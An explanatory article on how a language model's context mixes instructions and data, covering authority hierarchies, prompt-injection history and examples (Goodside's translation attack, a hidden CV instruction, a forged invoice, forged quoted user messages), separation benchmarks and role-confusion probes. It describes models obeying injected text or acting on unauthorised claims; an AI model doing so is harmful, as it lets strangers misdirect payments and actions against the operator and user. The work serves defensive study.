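# Why the inputs of an AI model carry instructions and authority as well as information, and how to classify, isolate and audit them

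## What a model's context contains and who writes it

A large language model is a program that takes in a sequence of text and computes how probable each possible next piece is. These pieces, called tokens, are short words, parts of longer words, punctuation marks and, in some models, fragments of images or sound. Software builds an answer by repeatedly picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the end of the sequence and running the model again. The model's context is everything it reads before it produces its next token. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, a model typically has a fixed maximum number of tokens it can take in or put out in one request. Engineers call this limit the context window.

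A model retains nothing between requests except what it learned in training. When a chatbot refers back to a question from ten minutes ago, or applies a refund rule written in March, software has copied that text into the context again for the current request. A deployed model's behaviour therefore depends on its context as well as its training, and many people who had no part in the training can write to the context. Some of it comes from users and some from the operator, the company that builds a product on the model. The rest can come from web pages, emails, other programs and the model's own earlier output.

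### How software builds the context

Developers who build on a chat model usually send it a list of messages. In OpenAI's format, every message has a role: system for text that OpenAI adds, developer for the operator, user for the person typing, assistant for the model's own output, and tool for the output of a program. Before the model runs, a short piece of formatting code called a chat template joins the messages end to end and inserts special tokens, called role tags, that mark where each role's message begins. AI companies train their models on conversations in this format, so the tags affect what a model does, but the model still receives a single sequence.

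Companies name the parts of a context differently. In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the intended behaviour of its Claude models, the operator typically speaks through the "system prompt". OpenAI puts the operator's text in the developer role and keeps the system role for itself. Anthropic's usage is more common.

A role tag shows which role the software assigned to a message, not necessarily who wrote it. OpenAI describes the user role as both the place for end users' input and a catch-all for other data. Developers can send "assistant" messages that the model never generated. When a person pastes a contract into a chat box, text that someone else wrote is sent under the user tag.

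Much of a modern model's context comes from sources other than the conversation. With retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the request and copies the best matches into the context. Memory works similarly, but the stored text is notes from earlier sessions, often written by the model itself. Tools are programs the model can call, for example to search the web or send an email, and each needs a description in the context so that the model can call it correctly. The wording of these descriptions affects when the model calls a tool and what it does with the result, so *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, 2026) calls them behavioural instructions, even though they look like technical documentation.

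Tools also make the context grow while the model works. To call a tool, the model produces a message addressed to it, with the arguments it needs. Software outside the model runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation as a tool message, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until the model produces a message that marks the end of its turn. One user request may lead to dozens of model calls, and by the later ones most of the context can be text the user has never seen.

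Bousetouane uses the term "context assembly" for the run-time process that determines which sources enter the context, in what order, and with what priority and degree of trust. It also determines what stays out. When a ChatGPT conversation outgrows the context window, OpenAI's software shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts the model can still see.

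### An assistant that pays invoices

Suppose a company runs an assistant that pays supplier invoices arriving by email. An accounts clerk types a request to pay the invoice that came in this morning. The model calls a mailbox tool, the software appends the email to the context, and the model now has to decide what payment to make. The context at this point holds five blocks, where a context block is a stretch of the context with one origin. The token counts are illustrative and leave out the model's own short call to the mailbox.

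| Block | Tokens | Who could have written it | What it is meant to do | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 1,200 | The operator, or anyone who can edit the operator's files | Set the rules: whom to pay, up to what sum, when to ask a person | Alter every payment the assistant makes |
| Request | 40 | The user, or the author of anything the user pastes in | Start the task | Start a payment the user has no business making |
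| Tool descriptions | 900 | The third party that runs the tool server | Explain how to read mail and make payments | Lead the model to the wrong tool or the wrong arguments |
| Email | 600 | Anyone who has the address | Supply the amount, the due date and the bank account | Supply false details, or contain orders to the model |
| Memory note | 80 | The model, last week, drawing on whatever it was reading then | Carry a useful fact forward, such as a supplier's payment terms | Carry forward an error, or text that an outsider planted |

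The operator and the user wrote 1,240 of the 2,820 tokens, or 44%. The third party's tool descriptions make up 32%, the email 21% and the memory note 3%. So the people the assistant is supposed to serve wrote less than half of what it reads, even in this modest case with one email and no web pages.

A block's share of the context is a poor guide to what it can do. An account number takes up perhaps a dozen tokens, but it determines where the money goes. The memory note is the smallest block, and its origin is the least clear. The model wrote it, but if the model was summarising an email at the time, the email's sender also influenced its content.

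### Influence, instruction and authority

Influence is the effect that a block in fact has on what the model outputs. One can define it by comparison. Run the model on the full context C, run it again without the block B, and see how far the probabilities move:

p(output | C) compared with p(output | C without B)

Every block has some influence in this sense, because the model computes its probabilities from the whole sequence. The effect is often too small to change a single word of the output, but its size depends on the block's content, which is chosen by whoever writes the block.

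Authority is the right to direct the system or to permit an action. People assign it through the deployment's policy, so it cannot be found by measuring the model. OpenAI's policy ranks sources from highest to lowest authority: fixed rules that nobody can override, OpenAI's own system-level instructions, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and default guidelines that context can displace. The model's own earlier messages, tool outputs, and quoted or untrusted text inside any other message rank last, under the heading "No Authority". Anthropic distinguishes principals (Anthropic, operators and users), whose instructions the model should give weight to, from everyone else. Documents, search results and tool outputs do not come under principals and are classed as "conversational inputs". If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should note that they are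 there and then act on what its principals want.

An instruction is text that the model treats as something to carry out, whether or not its author has authority. Grammar doesn't determine whether text is an instruction, because a model can treat a polite statement of fact as one and fail to do so with an imperative sentence in capital letters.

Every block has influence but only some blocks have authority, and the security problem is the mismatch between the two. An email with no authority can redirect a payment, and a model can fail to follow a rule with full authority because it gave the rule too little weight. A written policy does not remove this mismatch. OpenAI states that its production models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always match the constitution's ideals. The policies also change. The ranking above comes from the October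 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, and OpenAI reorganised the document around five values on October 29, 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

Even a model that follows its policy perfectly can have trouble judging how much authority an input has, because one party can delegate authority to another. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should ignore instructions in a tool output unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates authority to that output. A user who tells an agent to install a program by following the installation guide has delegated some authority to whoever wrote the guide, but how much is far from obvious. The clerk's request raises the same difficulty, since paying an invoice means taking the amount and the account from the invoice.

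How far a model should believe a text and how far it should obey it are also separate decisions, and an attacker can try to influence either decision. For example, Anthropic wants Claude to rely on the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty, and to be sceptical of low-quality websites, although neither has any authority over Claude.

### Prompt injection

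Prompt injection is an attack in which a model obeys text that has no authority. The name dates from 2022. The software developer Simon Willison credits it to a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who asked on May 13 of that year whether services built on OpenAI's GPT-3 model were open to an equivalent of SQL injection (Willison, 2025). SQL injection is an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The security company Preamble had already reported the weakness privately to OpenAI on May 3, as it recounts in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*.

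The term caught on in September, after Willison (2022) proposed it in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* for a trick that Riley Goodside had just demonstrated. Goodside told GPT-3 to translate a text into French, but the text contained an instruction to disregard that order and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, and did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain directions meant to deceive and that the model must not follow them. Willison pointed out that applications built on GPT-3 worked the same way. The developer wrote the first part of a string, the program appended the user's input, and the model received the result as one piece.

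In a direct injection, the attacker is the user. A few days after Willison's article, a recruitment startup launched a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work. Users soon got it to recite its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president. The startup had given these users the authority to prompt a reply, but not to replace the bot's instructions.

An indirect injection arrives in content that someone else asked the model to process, so the attacker needs no access to the system. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate hides an instruction in the CV to approve it for interview, which the model reads but the recruiter doesn't see. The article attributes the flaw more to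 the application than to the candidate's wording, because developers join their own instructions to untrusted content and then treat the response as if there were a firm boundary between the two, although current models don't enforce one.

Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though people often use the terms interchangeably, which Willison (2024) objected to. By his definition, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, a jailbreak tries to get past the safety filters built into the model itself. Prompt injection attacks an application and is possible only when someone has combined trusted and untrusted text. A clerk who coaxes the invoice assistant into writing malware has jailbroken it, while a stranger whose email makes it send money has carried out a prompt injection, and the victim is the company that received the email.

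Not everyone separates jailbreaking from prompt injection. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that two widely used catalogues of attacks, the OWASP Top 10 for language models and MITRE ATLAS, both file jailbreaking under prompt injection. This makes some sense, since both attacks work through crafted input. But a published success rate for "prompt injection" may then count either kind of attack, and a defence against one may not stop the other.

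### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) named the underlying problem in computer security long before language models. It tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there and, because it did, let it overwrite the billing records.

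The user could not have overwritten that file directly. The compiler did it for the user with a permission it held for another purpose. That makes the compiler a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the person who invoked it and the staff who installed it, with no way to specify which it was using for a given write. He finds that the obvious patches fail. The compiler could refuse to write to the system directory, but some users have legitimate reasons to write there. It could refuse that one file name, but other files are sensitive too.

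His remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. The user would hand over a capability for the output file instead of its name. The user held no capability for the billing records, so they could not have handed one over.

David C recommends thinking of prompt injection as a confused deputy problem. But while engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, he regards language models as "inherently confusable". In his view, designers can reduce the risk and limit the damage but cannot remove the flaw. This judgement is about the model and leaves open how much the software around it can prevent.

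The invoice assistant fits Hardy's pattern closely. It holds the company's permission to make payments, and it takes the destination from a text that anyone could have sent. Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice in a regular supplier's name, with the usual layout, a plausible amount and a changed bank account. The fraudster does not need permission to move the company's money, because the assistant already has it. The email does not need to contain any instructions, only a false account number where the assistant expects the supplier's. Telling the model to ignore instructions in emails would therefore not stop this payment, and the model cannot ignore emails altogether because they contain the invoices it has to pay.

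## Why a model's input does not separate instructions from data

Many prompt injections work because a model receives its operator's rules and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, and nothing forces it to treat them differently. Older computer systems had a similar weakness. Engineers reduced it by recording which parts of the input the machine was allowed to execute and keeping that record where an attacker could not change it.

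### How older systems keep the two apart

A computer stores programs and the data they work on in the same memory, both as bytes. A program might reserve 64 bytes for a customer's name and then copy in the input without checking its length. An input longer than 64 bytes spills into neighbouring memory, which can include the address from which the processor will fetch its next instruction. In a buffer overflow attack, the attacker sends an input that contains machine code and replaces that address with the code's location, so the processor runs the code.

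The standard remedy is for the operating system to mark each region of memory as writable or executable, but never both. The processor runs code only from executable regions. Input goes into writable memory, so it cannot run whatever it contains, and the system does not need to inspect its bytes. AMD introduced the hardware for this, the no-execute (NX) bit, in 2003, according to *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026).

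Intruders still overwrote addresses, but now pointed them at useful fragments of code already in the program. In such an attack, everything the intruder supplies remains data, yet it determines what the machine does. Pant and colleagues count roughly three decades from the discovery of buffer overflows to a mature set of defences, which included randomised memory layouts and programming languages that rule out the bug.

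Databases had the same trouble with text. Suppose a program looks up a supplier's bank account by pasting a typed name into a query written in SQL, the usual database language:

`SELECT account FROM suppliers WHERE name = 'Acme'`

If someone types O'Brien, the apostrophe ends the name after the O, and the database tries to read the rest as SQL and reports an error. An attacker can type something after the apostrophe that is valid SQL, such as a condition that is always true, and the query then returns every supplier's account. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the value separately:

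`SELECT account FROM suppliers WHERE name = ?`

The database parses this line first, so the command can only look in one table, compare one column and return another. The typed name then fills the gap as a plain value. The database compares O'Brien, apostrophe included, with each stored name. It does the same with an attacker's text, which matches no supplier, so the query returns nothing.

Parameterised queries protect only the structure of the command. If a clerk types the wrong supplier's name, the database returns the wrong account, and if a fraudster has changed the stored account number, it returns the false number.

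### Why the NCSC thinks prompt injection is different

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns developers not to expect an equivalent of the parameterised query for language models. In SQL, he argues, an instruction is something the database engine does, and data is something it stores or uses in a query. The engine handles them differently, so a developer only has to make sure it never treats data as an instruction. A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no such division for the developer to preserve.

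Developers can try to detect injections, train models to give instructions priority, or mark which text is data. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one, so he calls the models "inherently confusable". He adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. He also worries that prompt injection could follow the same course as SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on databases but few had protected themselves. Better habits became the default only after a decade of leaks.

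He is right that nothing in current models enforces the distinction, but a model can still learn it. Role tags do affect behaviour, and Pant and colleagues found that the internal representations of system prompts and user messages in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, differ somewhat, though they overlap at every layer examined. The practical question is how reliable the learned distinction is, which researchers can measure.

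### Measuring separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues proposed the first formal measure of instruction-data separation in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (2024). They treat a model as a function that takes an instruction and some data as separate arguments and returns a probability distribution over outputs. The definition doesn't specify how the model handles the two arguments, so it fits any architecture.

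The test uses a task s, some data d and a probe x, which is a short text that could serve as a task of its own. The researcher puts the probe among the data, then among the instructions, and compares the outputs:

separation(g) = average of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

Here D is some measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, the plus sign joins two texts, and the average runs over many combinations of s, d and x. If a model pastes its two arguments together, the position of the probe makes no difference and the score is zero. If it never acts on its data, the outputs should differ a great deal. But because D ignores direction, a model that acted only on its data would also score high.

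Nobody can compute this score exactly, because a model has far too many possible outputs and many companies do not publish the probabilities. Zverev and colleagues therefore use a stand-in that needs only the text of the answers. Each probe has a one-word answer, called the witness, that is very unlikely to appear unless the model has acted on the probe. In their main example, the task is to classify a text as positive, negative or neutral. The text describes a product launch that met with indifference, and the probe at the end asks what a group of crows is called. The answer, "murder", would be out of place in an analysis of a product launch. GPT-4 classified the text as negative and then answered the probe, while GPT-3.5 answered only "neutral".

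The stand-in gives two numbers. Utility is the share of all items in which the witness appears when the probe is among the instructions, where the model ought to answer it. The empirical separation score is the share of those items in which the witness disappears when the probe is moved to the data. This also removes the oddity about direction.

Suppose a model is tested on 100 items. It answers the probe in 90 of them when the probe is an instruction, and in 60 of those 90 it also answers when the probe is data. It keeps the two apart in the other 30, so its separation is 30/90 = 0.33 and its utility is 90/100 = 0.90. Both numbers are necessary because a model that answered only three probes as instructions and none of them as data would have a perfect separation of 1.00 but a utility of only 0.03.

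Their dataset, SEP (short for "Should it be Executed or Processed?"), has 9,160 items. It was built from 30 kinds of task and 100 probes, all written by hand, and GPT-4 generated most of the remaining text. None of the nine models they tested had a separate input for data, so they put instructions in the system prompt and data in the user message. The table gives separation and then utility, in per cent, for five of the models. Its last row gives the average over all seven open models. They did not fine-tune GPT-4, which they could not access directly.

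| Model | No special measures | With the best prompt found | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8 / 83.3 | 95.3 / 96.6 | not tested |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2 / 36.7 | 92.4 / 15.3 | 95.0 / 30.1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3 / 84.8 | 30.8 / 86.2 | 97.0 / 69.2 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8 / 86.0 | 49.8 / 74.0 | 98.4 / 51.6 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 44.3 / 83.3 | 62.6 / 59.7 | 93.3 / 16.5 |
| Average, open models | 37.5 / 67.8 | 52.6 / 62.3 | 95.5 / 50.0 |

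These models are long out of date, and the first column makes them look worse than they were. Companies train models to do what users ask, so answering a question about crows in a user message is not much of a fault. The second column is fairer because the prompt told the model which part was data and not to follow instructions in it. GPT-4 then did very well, although it may have had an advantage because it had largely written the dataset. Even so, judging by its scores, it answered about 400 probes it had been told to ignore. Fine-tuning brought every open model above 93%, but average utility fell from 67.8% to 50.0%, so part of the gain came from the models becoming worse at following legitimate instructions.

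Within a model family, the smaller or older model tended to separate instructions from data better. Zverev and colleagues suggest that larger models carry out the probe as well as the main task because they can handle two tasks at once, which small models struggle to do. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in newer models, using a test with no attacker. They hid three stray remarks in each text, such as an editor's note or a leftover formatting hint, and passed a model only if it did the user's task correctly and acted on none of them. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, without step-by-step reasoning, the pass rate fell from 66% for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 38% for the largest (235 billion). Reasoning lowered the pass rate for the small and medium models but raised it for the largest.

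To find out why, Su and colleagues compared how surprising a distracted answer and a correct one were to each model. The distracted answer was 2.24 times as surprising as the correct one to the smallest model, but only 1.30 times as surprising to a model with 32 billion parameters. Some of this narrowing may be an artefact, because the distracted answers all came from the largest Qwen3 model, and the larger of the other Qwen3 models may write more like it. The fall in pass rates does not depend on that comparison. Size alone does not determine the pass rate, since further training on 2,000 examples raised an 8-billion-parameter model's rate from 60.0% to 75.5% when the task was in the system prompt.

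More recent work on SEP mostly reports attack success rates, which are not comparable with the separation scores above. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B with the untrusted text in its own message type. At least one of six fixed attacks succeeded on 99.4% of items against the unprotected model. The figure fell to 28.9% with Meta-SecAlign, the strongest earlier training method in the comparison, and to 1.3% with the paper's own method. The researchers then trained a separate attacking model against each version and gave it ten attempts per item. These attackers succeeded on 94.0% of items against Meta-SecAlign and 9.0% against the paper's own method. That method left average scores on ordinary tasks unchanged.

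Peng and colleagues also found the witness unreliable as evidence of success, and counted an attack only if two judging models, asked three times each, agreed every time. In one of their examples, the attacker's text asks the model to add a sentence that already contains the witness, "winter". A model could produce the word by quoting the text without obeying it, which suggests one reason the witness is unreliable.

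### Can anyone forge a learned boundary?

A fall from 94% to 9% shows that training can improve separation a great deal. Whether it could ever provide a guarantee is a theoretical question, and Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, answer no. They set three conditions for a system that sorts inputs into commands and data:

- Unforgeability: the sorting depends on an authenticated channel or a fixed property of the representation, and never on a reading of the content.
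- Verifiability before execution: the system can check the classification before it acts, and nothing the attacker writes can alter it.
- Non-bypass: no input classified as data can bring about an operation reserved for commands.

A parameterised query meets all three. The no-execute bit meets the first two, but attacks that reuse a program's own code bypass the third.

Their theorem concerns systems in which trusted and untrusted text reach the model in a single stream of tokens, and only the tokens and the model's own computation determine what counts as a command. They argue that for any such system, an attacker could write some text that gives the model a non-zero probability of treating an untrusted passage as a trusted instruction. In their proof sketch, a model that judges by content has learned a boundary between texts that look like commands and texts that do not. An attacker can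 look for a text on the other side of that boundary by imitating official wording or by trial and error. The same holds for a second model that screens the input, if it reads the same stream.

The core argument is hard to dispute. An operator and a stranger can write the same sentence, and a judge who sees only the sentence has to treat both alike. But "non-zero probability" is a very weak conclusion. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability above zero, so if software samples from the full distribution, any output can occur, with or without an attacker. The theorem applies equally to a model that fails on half of all attacks and one that fails on one in a trillion. Bhattarai and Vu say explicitly that they are ruling out guarantees and do not claim that every deployment will fall or that training never helps.

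Security engineers already accept some chance of failure. Someone who guesses a 128-bit cryptographic key at random has one chance in about 3.4 × 10^38 of being right, and nobody considers that a flaw. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google and several universities and companies, explains that engineers can rely on a conventional security component because it behaves deterministically, or because a hard mathematical problem bounds its chance of failure. Nobody has such a bound for a language model. Testers can measure its failure rate only for the attacks they try. Meta-SecAlign's failure rate of 28.9% would have seemed a reasonable estimate until a stronger attacker raised it to 94.0%.

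The failure rate still matters a lot in practice. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An attacker who sends a hundred emails has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once if p is 1%, and a 0.01% chance if p is one in a million. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, ask readers to imagine memory protection built on a no-execute bit that works only with some probability. Attackers would keep trying until it failed. That is a strong reason not to make a model the only barrier in front of a bank account, but a low enough failure rate may be acceptable where a mistake does little harm or is easy to reverse.

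Genuine role tags do not solve the problem either. Software can ensure that only it inserts the real tags, which makes them largely unforgeable. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, the attacker controlled only the text inside the untrusted message, and the Meta-SecAlign model had been trained not to follow instructions in that message, yet the trained attacker nearly always succeeded. Only the model's training enforced the tag, so the condition that failed was non-bypass.

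Pant and colleagues express a related limit in statistics. Imagine a judge who sees only the model's internal representation of a text and must decide whether it came from a trusted source, when trusted and untrusted are equally likely. The lowest error rate the judge can achieve is

error = ½ (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 when trusted and untrusted texts have identical distributions and 1 when the two never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, the lowest possible error rate in telling them apart is 1%. For single tokens, some overlap is certain, because a word such as "the" enters the model as the same vector whether it comes from the system prompt or an email. Deeper in the model, where the surrounding text has altered the vectors, overlap is an assumption.

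They also argue that no defence inside such a model can guarantee that its protected decisions, such as whether to call a tool, will stay the same however someone phrases or encodes the same untrusted content. The possible versions are endless, and training covers a finite number of them, so good behaviour on the training examples does not guarantee good behaviour on the rest. The last step of the proof concludes that the model will fail on some of the rest, which does not follow. The result does not apply to designs that build the separation in, for example by encoding trusted and untrusted text separately or by leaving the permission for each action to software outside the model. Pant and colleagues count ASIDE, which gives instruction and data tokens different vectors from the first layer on, as an early step towards such designs.

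### Agents need some of the instructions in their data

A model that never acted on anything in its data would be safe from injected orders but would be a poor agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives two examples of useful tasks that involve taking direction from text the user did not write: learning to use a programming interface from its documentation and following links on a web page. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent asked to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site where software teams track their work. The agent opens the issue, sees that it depends on another one, and summarises both. The user never mentioned the other issue but would probably be glad of the result.

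Agents already depend on such text. When no instruction covers the matter, they carry out the steps that a tool's error message suggests, as *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) notes. Manuals also affect how well agents work, even when no attacker has altered them. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared agents that could read the documentation of different business programs. One manual listed every function without saying which ones suited common jobs, and agents that read it made needlessly complicated plans and used many of their tool calls to look things up. Another explained, task by task, how to create and manage each kind of record, and agents that read it made the right calls.

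Ranking data below instructions can also produce the wrong answer when the data is right. Coding agents often receive a file of project rules as an instruction, but they receive the code itself as tool output, which ranks lower. If the code has changed and the file has not, the agent may follow the file's outdated description of the code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* proposes adding one sentence to the user's own instructions that gives existing code precedence. The user thereby delegates authority to the code, so an agent that follows the code is also following an instruction.

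Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that looking for instructions hidden in data is the wrong way to think about prompt injection. They describe an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. Whether the agent should act depends on whether the approval is real, and a defence that cuts the agent off from the email's content would also block genuine approvals.

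They tested this with 4,200 pairs of emails to an assistant that could send replies. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which either falsely claimed prior authorisation or made a neutral request. Two injection detectors from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, barely distinguished the two versions. Given one email of each kind, they rated the one with the false claim as more suspicious 43% and 59% of the time respectively, where guessing would give 50%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the detectors respond to the typical wording of attacks, which these emails avoid, and no detector can determine from an email alone what the user has authorised.

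Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's comparison of two models gives more reason to doubt the idea of training in a strict separation. When the user had asked only for a summary, an ordinary Llama model with 70 billion parameters replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority. The version trained with SecAlign to resist injections replied to 88.2%. When asked to flag suspicious content in a set of human-written injections, the SecAlign version flagged 54.6% of them, against 89.8% for the ordinary model. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training suppressed reactions to typical attack wording without teaching the model what a user has delegated. One pair of models is not enough to establish how common this is.

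They support the argument with a small theorem. Two situations may look identical to the agent after every check it can make, even though the action is appropriate in one and an attacker has produced the same appearance in the other. The agent must take the action with the same probability q in both, so it carries out the attack with probability q and fails the legitimate request with probability 1 − q. These error probabilities always add up to 1, and better training cannot lower their sum.

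How often such pairs arise depends on what the agent can check. When a supplier emails new bank details, the invoice assistant may be unable to tell a real change from a fraud by reading the message, but a phone call to the number already on file would usually settle it. Provenance helps in the same way. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had one model write and revise emails until an assistant sent a reply the user had not authorised, and the attack succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The model's most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user inside a quoted thread. A system that kept an authenticated record of what the user actually said would expose that forgery, so their most successful attack partly supports separating sources.

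### What browsers do with other people's code

Web browsers faced a version of this problem with code. A page often needs scripts from other companies, for maps, payments or advertising, so the browser has to run code it receives while the page is loading. Refusing all of it would break much of the web. Christodorescu and colleagues see this dynamic loading of code as the closest parallel to an agent that picks up new instructions as it works.

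Browsers let the code run and limit what it can reach. A Content Security Policy specifies which scripts a page may load. The same-origin policy restricts which of the page's data a third party's script can read, and a sandboxed frame isolates embedded content from the rest of the page. Subresource Integrity checks that a script has not changed since the developer approved it. None of these rules requires the browser to judge whether the code is malicious.

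Browser defenses rely on knowing where code came from and on isolating it, and agents mostly lack both, according to Christodorescu and colleagues. A browser can usually identify a script's origin because it fetched the script from an explicit address over an encrypted connection. An agent's instructions arrive mixed into one context, and their origin is hard to establish unless software keeps labels outside the token stream. A browser also runs scripts in a sandbox with strictly enforced boundaries. The nearest equivalent inside a model is a learned ranking of sources, which the model follows most of the time but not always.

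The comparison suggests that limiting what data can trigger is more workable than building a model that ignores its data. Bhattarai and Vu's non-bypass condition prevents data from triggering only the operations that the system reserves for commands, and the designer decides which those are. An agent could follow a stranger's installation guide inside a sandbox that holds no passwords. The invoice assistant could take the amount and due date from an email but need a person's approval for any change to a supplier's bank account. A false amount could still get through, just as a parameterised query will return a false account number.

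That list of reserved operations is harder to write for an agent than for a browser. The owner of a website knows which scripts its pages need and can write the policy in advance. A user who asks an agent to "sort out the invoices" has not said which files it may open or which payments it may make. The user often expects the agent to work that out from the documents it finds, some of which an attacker may have written.

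## How models judge who is speaking

An agent that works from documents has to keep track of which text came from its user and which came from a stranger. In principle, the model just has to find the latest role tag and read the role it names, because only the software can insert real tags. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) proves that a tiny two-layer network can do this without error for any conversation up to a set length.

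Training does not necessarily produce that rule, however. In ordinary conversations, a user's message has a user tag, sounds like a person asking for something, and appears where user messages normally do. A model that relies on any one of these cues will nearly always be right, so training does little to favor the tag over the others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models rely mostly on how a text sounds. As a result, a model treats text that imitates a role as if it came from that role, whatever its tag, which they call "role confusion".

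### How a role probe works

A model's behaviour cannot settle whether this is true, because a model that obeys text on a web page may have misclassified the text as the user's, or classified it correctly and obeyed anyway. Ye and colleagues therefore examined hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for every token at every layer. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of a token from its hidden state, while the model stays unchanged.

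Training a probe on real conversations would spoil the measurement. User messages contain many questions, and the reasoning that many models write before they answer has its own style. The probe could score perfectly by recognising these styles alone, which would reveal nothing about the tags.

Ye and colleagues avoided this by keeping the text constant. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text, up to 1,024 tokens long, and made five copies of each, wrapped in system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags. They ran the model on all 1,250 sequences, kept the hidden states of the passages and threw away those of the tags. Then they fitted a standard linear classifier, separately for each layer:

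P(role r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s)

Here h is a token's hidden state, w_r and b_r are the weights the probe learns for role r, and the sum runs over all the roles. The probe outputs a probability for each role, and these add up to 1. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role "Userness" and that of the reasoning role "CoTness", after "chain of thought", the usual name for a model's written reasoning.

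Every passage appears under every tag, so the probe can't identify the tag from the wording and can succeed only by using the difference that the tag makes. Position could also have revealed the tag, because some models put their final answer after a stretch of reasoning. Ye and colleagues added random filler to the other copies of the passage to even out their positions.

The guarantee that style cannot help the probe applies only during training. When the model reads a real conversation, style may still shift hidden states in the same direction as a tag does, and the experiments test whether it does.

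### Style against tags

The first test used gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, and a short conversation about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, and the user's and assistant's text stayed at 5% or below. Ye and colleagues then removed every tag, and the reasoning still averaged 83%. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the reasoning averaged 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness.

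That result comes from a single conversation and a model unusually well suited to the test. In an online write-up of the paper, Ye and colleagues note that a linear probe can identify the reasoning role in fewer models than it can the user and assistant roles, and that it works especially well on gpt-oss-20b. In a larger test, they measured the users' messages in 200 conversations twice, first under the correct tags and then with the entire conversation inside tool tags, as if it had come from a web page. The table gives the average scores in per cent.

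| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 87.6 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 85.2 | 10.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 78.7 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 75.7 | 19.5 |

If models judged who was speaking by the tags alone, the middle column would be close to zero. Text in the assistant's style gave a similar result. Even inside tool tags, it averaged between 85% and 98% for the assistant role, depending on the model.

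The tag counts as evidence of who is speaking, but the style of the text usually outweighs it. Ye and colleagues go too far in concluding that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", that is, in the model's hidden states. The probes identify tags accurately on neutral text, so the tags must leave a trace. They also have some effect on styled text. For gpt-oss-20b, a fall from 99.7% to 87.6% means the odds in favour of "user" dropped from about 330 to 1 to about 7 to 1. In the other three models the odds fell by half or less.

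The scores for the imitated role and the real one are also closer when the imitation is a small part of a genuine tool output. In 100 attacks that hid a command in a web page, the command averaged 51% Userness and 33% Toolness.

The position of text is another cue to who is speaking. Ye and colleagues stripped the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens from the start. The prompt scored about 5% for the system role, while untagged text at the start scored close to 100%. They ran this test only on gpt-oss-20b.

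### Whether confusion predicts obedience

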